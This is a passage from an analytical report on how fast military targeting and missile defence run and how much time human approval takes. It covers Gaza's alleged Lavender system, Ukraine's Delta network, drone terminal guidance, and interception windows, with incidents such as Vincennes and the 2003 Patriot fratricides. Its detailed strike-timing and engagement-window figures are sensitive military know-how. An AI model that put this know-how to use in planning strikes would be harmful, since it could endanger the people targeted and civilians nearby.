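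Publication of the report has since become a political dispute. The Senate Armed Services Committee backed a bill that would limit Defense Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until the findings come out, according to Amnesty International USA. Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Press TV said in late November that Washington had still not published the report or formally accepted responsibility. Until Washington publishes it, the account of the ignored warnings rests on anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting their own agencies.

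### Twenty seconds per target

Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The most detailed allegations that this has already happened come from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 of them early in the war.

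One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, approving dozens a day, and feeling like a "stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was a man, since Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. According to the interviews, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake, and a 20-second check would have caught few of them.

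The officers appear to have had time for longer reviews. At 20 seconds each, 60 reviews take 20 minutes. An officer who did nothing else in a ten-hour shift could have spent ten minutes on each. At that pace, 62 officers could have worked through the whole list in about ten days. Ten minutes may still be too little to establish whether someone is a militant, but it would at least allow a look at the underlying intelligence. The officers said their superiors kept demanding more targets, and a lower quota would have removed that pressure.

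The Israeli military denies much of this. It says it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions. Both accounts could be partly true, because the rules don't show how long an officer under pressure spends examining each target. The officers were anonymous, and the military has published no record of review times that could be used to check their claims.

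The officers said that the army often bombed suspects at home and used another system to alert it when a man had gone inside. The only real time pressure was that he might leave again, which would be a reason to act quickly on the alert. Yet the interviews describe gaps of hours between some alerts and the strikes, and cases in which the bomb killed a family after the man had left. The army could have checked his identity days earlier, but it needed to confirm in the last few minutes before a strike that he was still at home. By these accounts, officers sometimes skipped this last check.

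## Finding and striking targets in the Russia-Ukraine war

Ukrainian forces say they have cut the time between spotting a Russian target and attacking it from hours or days to a few minutes. Most of the time saved had been spent copying and forwarding information and waiting, and a person still chooses nearly every target. The faster attacks therefore don't prove that war has become too fast for human approval, although people often cite them as proof.

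### The published times

The largest reported reduction is in the time taken to pass on a target's data for a strike. *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes* (Epstein, 2025) reports a claim by Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, that this once took up to 72 hours and that the army's shared digital map, Delta, cut it to about two minutes. In *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a battalion chief of staff describes a much smaller improvement for artillery, from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. The table adds times from Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shortens Kill Chain by 90 Percent Using Direct-to-Soldier Satellite Images*, and *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri.

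| Weapon or information | Who gave the figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Before | Now | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any target | Deputy minister, November 2025 | Detection | Unit receives the data | Up to 72 hours | About 2 minutes | Epstein |
| Any target | 8th Corps, March 2026 | Target report | Decision to strike | Up to 3 days | "Minutes" | Euromaidan Press |
| Artillery | Khartiia Corps battalion, August 2026 | Unit reports a position | First rounds leave the gun | At least 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes | Méheut and Konovalova |
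| Artillery | Defence ministry | Observer detects the target | First rounds leave the gun | 15–20 minutes or longer | Not given | Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |
| Artillery and tanks using the Armor app | Ifri, February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Over 25 minutes | 5–7 minutes | Kostiuk and colleagues |
| 155 mm howitzer with its crew ready | Deputy minister, November 2025 | Crew receives the order | Gun fires | Not given | A few minutes | Epstein |
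| Small attack drone | Deputy minister, November 2025 | Launch | Drone reaches the target | Not given | 3 minutes or more | Epstein |
| Long-range drones, rockets and missiles | Deputy minister, November 2025 | Planning begins | Launch | Not given | 30 minutes to several hours | Epstein |
| Commercial satellite images | Companies and soldiers, June 2026 | Not stated | Image reaches a soldier | Hours or days | 15 minutes or more | UNITED24 Media |

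These figures are hard to compare because they measure different intervals. Myronenko's two minutes end when a unit receives the data. He says a small drone launched from the ground then needs at least three more minutes to arrive. Ukraine can therefore spot and strike a target within two minutes only if a drone is already flying nearby.

Some of the comparisons also set a slow case from the past against a fast one from the present. Going from 72 hours to two minutes would be a 2,160-fold improvement, but the artillery figures imply a four- to sevenfold one. The 72 hours probably describe a report that went up through several headquarters and back down, whereas a battery working with its own observer was never that slow. NDTV cites a Ukrainian fighter who described a similar delay, saying that targets from human sources spent at least two days in central review.

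Nearly all the numbers come from the ministry that runs Delta, units that use it, or companies selling products, and none comes with a sample size. News outlets also change the numbers when they repeat them. The Khartiia officer gave a time for artillery, measured from a report to the first round. On the day his figure appeared, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* presented it as the time a drone strike takes from detection to impact. The newspaper Mirror Weekly, summarizing the same article, reported that Delta had cut the time to a matter of seconds.

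Public reports rarely say how long Russian units take to find and strike targets. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told Méheut and Konovalova that Russia was developing an equivalent of Delta and that Ukraine still had an edge. That suggests Russian units are slower on average, but it doesn't show by how much.

A proper measurement would cover every target anyone spotted, including those that got away. For each one, it would record when a sensor first showed it, when a person recognized it, when the report reached someone with authority to strike, and when that person decided. It would then record when a weapon became available, when it was fired and when it hit. It would also record when the target moved off and whether the crew had identified it correctly. Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American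 mission supporting Ukraine, proposes something similar for exercises. He wants units to time how long they take to reach a correct decision and count how often someone copies data by hand.

Ukraine may already have much of this data. Delta's mission-planning module has logged more than three million strike missions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* ("Ninefold growth"). But a mission log leaves out targets that disappeared before anyone launched, which matter most for judging whether approval takes too long.

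The closest thing to a breakdown of strike times by phase comes from another war, the 2020 fighting between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. In *Unmanned Aerial Systems as a Catalyst for Artillery Kill Chain Compression*, Havlík, Mušinka and colleagues (2026) studied five cases from that war. They used time codes from published videos and their own expertise as artillery specialists to estimate 15 to 25 seconds from detection to identification, 20 to 35 from identification to the decision to fire, and 30 to 50 from the decision to impact.

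By these estimates, the decision took about a third of the total time. That interval may also include relaying the order, and a published video can begin long after the drone first detected the target. In some of the cases, one aircraft both found and struck the target, so there was little to relay.

### Where the time went

Andreasen describes how the US Army still passes along target reports. A drone crew reads out the coordinates or types them into a chat, and sends a screenshot to a staff section. Someone enters the target into a command program, intelligence staff work on it in another, and someone else types it into the artillery's fire-control system. A headquarters ranks the target, assigns a weapon and sends the task back down. A target vehicle may drive off during this process.

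Ukraine has shortened this process with several programs, of which Delta is the broadest. When a soldier marks a howitzer on Delta's map, every nearby unit with permission can see it. The marker includes a picture and the name of whoever reported it, so a strike crew can ask that person whether the gun is still there. Users add more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. Software also scans drone video and detects a vehicle in an average of about 2.2 seconds, but a person still has to confirm what it is.

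Méheut and Konovalova watched this happen in an underground command post. The software put a red frame around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the coordinates, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. When the first drone missed, the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams in two other units. All of this once required a series of radio calls.

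Kropyva, a tablet program for artillery, saves time by calculating how to aim the gun, which crews used to do by hand with paper maps. It can also work offline. Kostiuk and colleagues report that updates to Kropyva can correct for differences between the propellant charges that Ukraine's allies supply. The two systems exchange data but, according to CSIS, are not fully integrated. In 2022, soldiers often used screenshots to move information between programs.

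GIS Arta, nicknamed "Uber for artillery", reduces the wait for a weapon by matching each target with a gun that can reach it. Target Hub, a newer part of Delta, shows which units are available to hit a target and keeps two units from attacking the same one. *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes an app that lets one operator assign targets to drone crews from a tablet without using the radio.

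Sharing weapons can save a surprising amount of time. Suppose a drone crew needs ten minutes per target, and targets turn up at random, on average every 12 minutes. The crew is idle for a sixth of the time, but the average target still waits about 25 minutes, because targets sometimes arrive in bunches. If two such crews take targets from a common list, the average wait drops to less than 12 minutes, even though nobody is working faster. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the targets stay put.)

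Delta could show officers a target within seconds, but software alone did not remove the longest delays, which came from reporting targets and waiting for approval. Myronenko said in November 2025 that 90% of combat units were actively using Delta. Yet the 8th Corps said in March 2026 that, before it tried Target Hub, writing a target report, sending it up the chain and waiting for a decision had sometimes taken three days. Euromaidan Press links such delays to officers' fear of punishment for acting without their superiors' consent.

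The faster units have also changed who decides on strikes. In Andreasen's account, Ukrainian commanders often set priorities, boundaries and restrictions, then give the authority to strike to the lowest level that can act. *Time Domain* (Honcharuk, 2026) describes a National Guard unit, Lasar's Group, whose scouts' findings directly determine where munitions go, without a layer of command in between. Honcharuk, a former prime minister, now chairs the board of a company that makes autonomous military systems. Both accounts describe a limited form of pre-authorization in which senior officers set the rules beforehand and a junior officer picks the target.

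Somebody still decides on each artillery strike, yet the whole process now takes three to five minutes instead of 20, so human judgement probably accounted for no more than three to five minutes of the original time. It likely took much less, since even a ready gun crew needs a few minutes to fire after getting the order. One or two minutes, or 5 to 10% of the original time, seems a reasonable guess.

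In the three-day cases, officers' work on the reports took a tiny share of the time. If five officers had each spent ten minutes on a report, they would have used 50 minutes, about 1% of 72 hours. Some of the time saved came from having fewer officers review each target, so the speed-up probably removed a few of Ukraine's checks as well as a lot of paperwork.

### How long a target stays

Speed matters because a target can get out of sight or out of range. George Gurrola and Martayn Van de Wall, two US Army officers writing for the Modern War Institute, describe how Russian troops shorten the time they are exposed. The troops stay under cover near the front and move fast when they have to, preferably in bad weather. Nets and thermal blankets hide them from drones, while jamming and interceptors keep the drones away.

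An attacker has four minutes to hit a truck in the open if it is travelling at 30 km/h and the next tree line is 2 km away. If the truck is travelling at 60 km/h, the attacker has two minutes. A soldier sprinting between trees may be visible for only a few seconds.

Artillery crews move after firing because firing gives away their position. According to the manufacturers, the Swedish Archer, a truck-mounted howitzer, can drive off about half a minute after its last round, while the towed American M777 needs two to three minutes. Havlík and colleagues advise crews to spend no more than 60 to 90 seconds at a firing position. If a Russian crew did that, a Ukrainian battery that fired three minutes after the report would miss it, no matter how quickly an officer approved the shot.

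In practice, many guns stay much longer. One officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the Delta record for a Russian howitzer, which listed when Ukrainian troops had first seen it, how many times they had attacked it, and which units had done so. A drone can also follow a gun to its next position. The deadline then depends on how long the drone can keep the gun in view, which may be much longer than the gun stays in one place.

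Soldiers usually have enough time to deliberate before striking a building, even when the information arrives fast. One Ukrainian unit, which received satellite images on its phones and tablets without the usual review in Kyiv, found armoured vehicles beside a building hidden by trees. The soldiers watched the building for three days, concluded that Russian officers were planning operations there, and sent drones, according to The Public's *Ukraine is using real-time satellite imagery to speed up drone strikes*. Former intelligence officials warn that skipping such reviews makes soldiers more likely to act on wrong information, UNITED24 Media reports. This unit seems to have used some of the time it saved to do its own checking.

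### What a 20-second approval adds

In this hypothetical example, a drone strike on a howitzer takes four minutes from start to finish. The step times below are assumptions, chosen to fit Myronenko's figure of three minutes or more for the drone's combined launch and flight.

| Step | Seconds | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| A reconnaissance crew recognizes the howitzer and marks it | 20 | Judgement |
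| The marker appears on the duty officer's screen | 5 | Transmission |
| The duty officer chooses an attack crew | 25 | Judgement |
| The crew prepares and launches the drone | 30 | Handling |
| The drone flies 4 km at 90 km/h | 160 | Flight |
| **Total** | **240** | |

Judgement takes 45 seconds here, slightly less than a fifth of the total, and flight takes two-thirds. If a commander also checks the video for 20 seconds before launch, the strike takes 4 minutes 20 seconds, or 8% longer. If the commander checks it during the flight instead, this adds no time, as long as the radio link holds and the pilot can still turn the drone back.

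Even when the 20 seconds add to the total, they matter only if the target leaves during them. If targets are equally likely to leave at any moment and stay for T minutes on average, the share still there after t minutes is e^(−t/T).

| Average stay | Still there after 20 minutes | After 4 min 20 s | After 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Almost none | 11% | 14% |
| 5 minutes | 2% | 42% | 45% |
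| 20 minutes | 37% | 81% | 82% |

For targets that stay five minutes on average, cutting the process from 20 minutes to 4 minutes 20 seconds raises the share still there at the end from 2% to 42%. Removing the approval as well adds only three percentage points. The approval makes a larger relative difference for very brief targets, because about one in seven of those still there after four minutes leave during the approval. But most very brief targets leave within the first four minutes.

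Whether those losses are acceptable depends on how many mistakes the check prevents. Suppose that five in every 100 reported targets are mistakes, such as a friendly vehicle, and that the commander recognizes half of them. If targets stay in place for an average of five minutes, the check loses about 2.7 chances to hit a real target and prevents about 1.2 wrongful strikes per 100 reports. By the earlier test for waiting, the check is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a missed target.

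The check would not require many people. Delta was helping to hit over 2,000 targets a day in October 2025, according to RBC-Ukraine. At 20 seconds per target, the check would take about 11 hours of work a day across the whole army.

Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a howitzer on clear video, but it is much too short to establish who lives in a house, which was the sort of judgement at issue in the Gaza interviews. It may also be too short to detect a good decoy. In one of the Karabakh cases, Azerbaijani forces attacked what looked like a valuable air-defence system without examining it closely, and used precision weapons on dummies. Havlík and colleagues blame the pressure to decide quickly.

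### The last few hundred metres

Attack drones in Ukraine are most likely to steer themselves at the end of the flight. A pilot normally flies the drone by watching video from its camera, but jamming or terrain often cuts the radio link near the target, and the pilot loses control just before impact.

Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot marks the target in the video, and a small computer on the drone tracks that part of the image and steers towards it. Kostiuk and colleagues explain that simpler versions follow visual contrast and need no training data, while more advanced ones learn to recognize types of object, which helps when something partly hides the target. The systems take over for the last few hundred metres. At 90 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in 12 seconds, so it typically steers itself only briefly, towards a target that a person chose.

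Jamming can make weapons that depend on a signal much less effective. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, dropped from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The best-known figures for drones come from a 2025 CSIS report by Bondar, which put the success rate at 10 to 20% under manual control and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation.

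Andreasen, however, writes for the Modern War Institute that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the final attack by hand because they destroy more targets that way. A good pilot can choose a weak spot, respond when the target moves, and notice when the tracker has locked onto the wrong object.

Both could be right, because the better method depends on how often the link fails. Suppose, hypothetically, that a skilled pilot hits 70% of the time when the link holds and never when it fails, while the tracker hits 50% of the time either way. Using the tracker for every attack is then better only if the link fails in more than 29% of them. A pilot who flies by hand and lets the tracker take over only when the link fails does better than either method alone. At a 29% failure rate, that combination would hit about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for each method. Bondar's averages may also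 include many inexperienced pilots and heavily jammed areas. If so, they would be weak evidence of how much a skilled pilot gains from the tracker.

Fibre-optic drones overcome jamming without autonomy. They trail a thin cable that carries the operator's commands and can't be jammed, so a person can steer the drone and call off the attack until impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot may be unable to stop the drone once the link is lost. If a civilian walks up to the target vehicle ten seconds before impact, the drone will probably still hit it. Designers could make the drone turn away whenever it loses contact, but then jamming would again be enough to stop an attack.

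A tracker also can't correct an earlier mistake. Andreasen points out that old coordinates or a poor identification can send a drone to the wrong place even if its guidance works perfectly. Whoever marks the target therefore needs to identify it correctly before the drone locks on.

Drones that choose their own targets appear to be rare. Andreasen calls systems that search, select and attack by themselves "uncommon". *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted press report, found no publicly known drone in the war that automates every step of a mission, though some designers have automated several steps in a row. One Ukrainian company, X-Drone, has trained software for drones to search for and identify a stationary target. Drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

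The best-known claim of an attack without a human operator's involvement concerns the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that can recognize up to 64 types of military target. In October 2023 its developer told New Scientist that the drone had already carried out such attacks on a small scale. The claim is plausible given what the drone can do, but the company had an interest in making it and gave no date, place or target that others could check.

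## Intercepting missiles in flight

Defenders don't control the deadline for intercepting a missile, and it is often very short, so interception is the clearest case for machine-speed response. But the time available to decide ranges from a few seconds to several minutes, depending mostly on how far away the missile is when the defender first detects it.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement has seven steps, whether the defender is a ship or a battery on land.

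1. **Detection.** The radar picks up an echo that stands out from waves, birds and rain.
2. **Track.** A computer links several echoes into a path and estimates speed and heading.
3. **Identification.** The system sends a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The crew also compares the track with air routes and known flights.
4. **Weapon assignment.** The computer works out which interceptor can reach the target, and where.
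5. **Launch.**
6. **Fly-out.** The interceptor flies for seconds or minutes while the radar keeps correcting its course.
7. **Assessment.** The radar shows whether the target is still coming. If it is, the crew may have time for a second shot.

Computers already do nearly all the work of intercepting a missile except identification and the decision to fire. In an interview for CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan says that Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, works in milliseconds and that any delay can be lethal. Druggan was in charge of missile defence for Aegis at the time. He is right about tracking, because a target flying at 3.4 km/s moves 340 metres in a tenth of a second. But the computer keeps updating the track while an officer decides whether to launch, so taking ten seconds to approve uses up ten seconds of the time available to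 launch without making the interceptor's aim out of date.

Commanders can also answer some of the crew's questions before the attack. In *An Operator's View on the Hypersonic Threat*, Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson write that an operator has "mere seconds" to settle whether the target is on the list of places to defend, whether the warhead is nuclear, whether the battery has a suitable interceptor, and how many to fire. A commander can draw up the list and set the number of interceptors days earlier, but the crew can't determine what the object is or where it is going until it appears.

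### Seconds or minutes

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020) collects published missile speeds, radar ranges and interceptor speeds. The table uses many of these figures in the earlier window formula, again allowing 10 seconds for tracking and launch.

| Threat | Flight time | Where the defender first tracks it | Window for one shot | Window if a second shot must remain possible |
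|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket fired from 10 km | 45 s | 9 km | 19 s | 3 s |
| Subsonic anti-ship cruise missile | About 3 min from 50 km | Just under 28 km, ship's radar | 69 s | 51 s |
| Ballistic missile fired from 300 km | Just under 5 min | 100 km, Patriot radar | 62 s | None |
| Ballistic missile fired from 1,500 km | About 9 min | 1,000 km, THAAD radar | About 5 min 20 s | About 4 min 30 s |
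| Hypersonic glide weapon fired from 2,500 km | About 12 min | 310 km, Aegis radar | 47 s | None |
| The same weapon, tracked by satellite | About 12 min | 1,500 km | About 6 min 30 s | About 4 min 20 s |

Patriot and THAAD are American land-based systems, and THAAD intercepts at longer range and higher altitude than Patriot. The defender has to stop the rocket 2 km out, the two ballistic missiles 15 and 50 km out, and the glide weapon 30 km out. These distances are assumptions, as are the rocket interceptor's speed (0.75 km/s) and the satellite's tracking range.

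The formula's constant speed is a poor approximation for a glide weapon, which slows down as it flies. Jones and colleagues put China's DF-17 at ten times the speed of sound, but Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson give a range of five to ten. At five times the speed of sound, the 47 seconds become a little over two minutes.

Detection range affects these results more than speed does. If the Aegis ship first tracked the 1,500 km ballistic missile also at 310 km, it would have about 68 seconds, not much more than the 47 it has against the glide weapon. The five minutes in the THAAD row come mostly from its radar's longer detection range.

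A crew can fire two interceptors at once when there is no time to see whether the first one hits. Wright reports in *MDA Test Successfully Intercepts Ballistic Missile Target* that an Aegis ship fired a salvo of two SM-6 interceptors at one medium-range ballistic missile in a 2023 test. This uses more interceptors but requires only one decision from the crew.

Jones and colleagues illustrate fully automated defence with the last 90 seconds of a DF-17 missile's flight, from radar detection to impact. They divide the kill chain into 17 equal steps of about five seconds each. This equal split makes a human decision look hopeless because it gives collecting radar data as much time as checking whether friendly forces are nearby. If computers completed 16 of the steps within the 10 seconds allowed for tracking and launch, a person could have up to 47 seconds for the remaining one.

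### What is different about hypersonic weapons

"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, but long-range ballistic missiles also fly that fast. Karako and Dahlgren explain in *Complex Air Defense* that hypersonic weapons combine that speed with the manoeuvrability of a cruise missile and, like cruise missiles, are hard to detect. Some are hypersonic cruise missiles, whose engines run throughout the flight. Others are glide vehicles, which a rocket carries up and releases to glide unpowered, typically at heights of 20 to 60 km.

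Flying low delays detection of a glide vehicle, as it does for a sea-skimming missile. A ballistic missile with a range of 1,500 km peaks at an altitude of about 375 km, so a radar near the target has a line of sight to it for most of its flight. A glide vehicle at 30 km doesn't rise above the same radar's horizon until it is about 730 km away. At the DF-17's assumed speed, it arrives three and a half minutes later. A more powerful radar at the target couldn't detect it any sooner. The Aegis ship in the table detects the weapon even later because its radar reaches only 310 km.

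A glide vehicle can manoeuvre, which keeps the defender from knowing where it will land. One minute before impact, a vehicle that can accelerate sideways at twice gravity can still shift its aim point by about 35 km. Ten seconds before impact, it can shift it by only 1 km. A crew that decides early therefore knows less about what the weapon threatens. THAAD is also poorly suited to intercepting glide vehicles because its interceptors work above an altitude of about 40 km, and a glide vehicle will probably be lower than that by the time it is in range, according to European Security & Defence.

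Satellites track the weapon from above, so the horizon doesn't hide it. In the example from Jones and colleagues, the DF-17 flies for just over 12 minutes and the ship's radar can track it only for the last minute and a half. Satellite tracking could give the crew at most about ten and a half more minutes to wake the captain, clear friendly aircraft from the area and agree on what to do. But to launch on satellite data, the ship needs a track accurate enough to guide an interceptor, which is much harder to provide than a warning. The table's second shot against the satellite-tracked weapon is also optimistic, because the first interceptor would have to fly for two minutes towards something that could turn away at any time.

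The US Navy and the Missile Defense Agency tested part of the interception process near Hawaii on 24 March 2025. A cargo plane released a medium-range ballistic missile carrying a manoeuvring hypersonic target. The destroyer USS Pinckney detected and tracked the target, then fired a simulated SM-6 at it. The Missile Defense Agency's *MDA and Navy accomplish next step in Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025) reports that satellite data went through fire-control processing to the ship. Because the interceptor was simulated, the test provides much more evidence about tracking than about whether an SM-6 would hit the target.

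The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, concluded from this test and computer models that Aegis can engage "select" hypersonic missiles near the end of their flight. Its fiscal 2025 report, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, also criticizes the Missile Defense Agency for often designing flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to be realistic. A live SM-6 shot at the same kind of target was planned next, but there is no public sign that it has taken place. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Defense Agency Plans Counter-Hypersonic Test in Fiscal 2027* describes another tracking and engagement test, in which a glide vehicle will fly up the American East Coast. The budget documents don't specify whether the test will include an attempt to intercept it. An interceptor designed for glide vehicles is not due until 2031.

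Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, is also at an early stage. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the shield's first large tests checked software and the links from sensors to weapons. In April 2026 a Pentagon official told senators that the American homeland had no defence against hypersonic weapons, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026).

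Combat gives some further evidence, but the targets were easier to intercept than glide vehicles. Ukraine said in August 2024 that it had intercepted 30 of 117 hypersonic missiles. Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson warn that outsiders don't know how many of the other 87 flew towards defended areas. They add that the Kinzhal, the Russian missile behind Ukraine's best-known successes, is really a ballistic missile that can barely manoeuvre. European Security & Defence mentions a reported Patriot interception in March 2024 of a Zircon, a true hypersonic cruise missile.

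### What automatic modes leave to people

Druggan describes four Aegis settings. In manual mode, people do everything. In semi-automatic mode, the system suggests actions. In automatic mode, it carries the engagement up to the point of firing and can sometimes fire by itself. "Auto special", which crews use only in certain situations, sets the whole process to run without a person. The crew also controls a separate switch that determines whether the ship can launch missiles at all. The captain is accountable for every weapon that leaves the ship, whatever the setting.

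| System | What people set beforehand | What the system does in automatic mode | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Rules about a track's speed, height, range, direction and identity | Matches tracks to the rules, assigns missiles and launches them | Turn off the firing switch or change the mode |
| Patriot | Which types of target it may engage by itself, how it classifies them, and safe corridors for friendly aircraft | Classifies and ranks tracks, then fires at those that qualify | Veto an engagement or put launchers on standby |
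| Phalanx | Automatic or manual fire, speed limits for targets, and directions in which the gun must not fire | Searches, tracks, fires and checks whether the target is still coming | Order it to hold fire |

An automatic mode is therefore a form of pre-authorization, and usually of supervised autonomy as well. Its safety depends on the rule it follows. A rule for sea-skimming missiles can be quite safe, because very little else flies fast towards a warship a few metres above the water. A rule covering anything unidentified within 30 km would be dangerous near an airport.

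Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence, leaves the least time for human authorization. Jones and colleagues give it a maximum range of about 5.5 km, which a missile travelling at 1 km/s covers in less than six seconds. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship in the Red Sea. If the missile was subsonic, it was five or six seconds from impact. The main human decision is when to switch the gun to automatic.

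Phalanx cannot distinguish friendly targets from hostile ones. In 1991 the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse an incoming missile. The frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with a few rounds. Nobody was hurt. Waiting for a person to approve that burst would have taken too long against a real missile, but the two crews could have agreed beforehand on who would use chaff and where.

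### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. At 10:17 a.m. the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and the ship's radar detected it almost at once. The crew came to believe it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. At 10:24 the ship fired two missiles, which hit about 20 seconds later.

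The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first considering the aircraft a possible threat and deciding to fire. That is far longer than the 7 to 12 seconds people needed in the driving experiments to take in a simple layout. But Rogers was also directing a gun battle and relying on what others told him.

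Members of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, but the Aegis recordings show it climbing. The large displays didn't show altitude, so operators had to compare numbers on a small screen to tell whether the plane was climbing or descending. One later explanation is that the system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant military aircraft that was descending. Most of the ship's radio warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive.

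Officers on the nearby frigate USS Sides had watched the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat, so people could reach the right answer in the time available. Rogers had first considered firing at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 away. At the airliner's speed, each further mile would have given the crew another nine or ten seconds, but at a growing risk if the aircraft was attacking.

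The machine's data were right, but whether it would have made a better decision depends on its firing rule. It would have spared the airliner if the rule required a descending track, but would have killed the passengers sooner if the rule was to fire at any aircraft that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles. The better remedy was to show the captain the correct altitude trend. Druggan wants AI to give crews cues of this kind, for example by pointing out that an aircraft turning hard is probably not an airliner.

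### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that their computers had misclassified, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad and that the aircraft's transponder had probably failed. The battery was also missing some of its communications equipment, so the crew had poor information about what else was in the air. They had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

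The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held fire for a while, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile. But such missiles normally come from aircraft, and Iraq's air force didn't fly during the invasion. Three days into the war, the crew could hardly have been sure that it wouldn't. Their headquarters could have considered this beforehand and told batteries not to fire on that classification alone.

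On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Scharre writes that the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone ordering the shot.

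A Defense Science Board task force later found that Patriot's operating procedures had been largely automatic and called for more operator involvement. It counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, which is about one in 20,000 flights but nearly one in five of its 11 engagements.

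The automatic mode was easier to justify against ballistic missiles than against aircraft, because there is less time to respond and a ballistic path is distinctive. The F/A-18 case shows that this justification holds only if the system can reliably recognize such a path. Jones and colleagues rate the check for nearby friendly forces as the riskiest of their 17 steps to automate, and it was the check that most justified a minute of human review in 2003. They would normally leave that decision to a person, but their 90-second scenario gives it to the computer.

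Having a person at the console was not enough. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado included an operator who could have refused to fire, but who had little information beyond the system's own classification of the target. To be useful, the operator needed independent evidence, such as a list of returning flights, and permission to doubt the system.

### Iran's missile salvos in 2025 and 2026

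Public tallies of Iran's salvos count missiles fired and intercepted but rarely include how long defenders had to decide, which we can estimate roughly from distance. Missiles aimed at Israel flew well over 1,000 km, so upper-layer defences such as THAAD had several minutes if they tracked the missiles early. DOT&E reports that THAAD helped defend Israel in fiscal 2025 and that American Aegis destroyers also engaged Iranian missiles. American bases in the Gulf were much closer to Iran, so defenders there often had about a minute.

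Larger salvos also leave less time to decide on each missile. Iran's 20 barrages at Israel on the first day of the 2026 war were reportedly small. If four missiles arrived together and the window was 5 minutes 20 seconds, a single officer approving interceptions one by one had 80 seconds for each. Between the start of the war and midnight, the barrages came about every 43 minutes on average. Commanders could use the gaps to correct a bad rule or change how many interceptors to fire at each missile, a choice that became more important as stocks ran down.

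The crews at Al Udeid air base in Qatar had much less time. On 23 June 2025 Iran fired about 14 missiles at the base. General Caine later told reporters that the young lieutenant directing the American Patriots had about two minutes to succeed or fail. Those two minutes also had to cover tracking, launch and the interceptors' flight, so the time left to decide was close to the 62 seconds the table gives for a 300 km missile. If all 14 had arrived together, 62 seconds would have left one officer 4.4 seconds for each, enough to press a button but not to judge a track. Patriot stopped most of them, though at least one hit the base. DOT&E says only that Patriot showed "some capability" against the raid.

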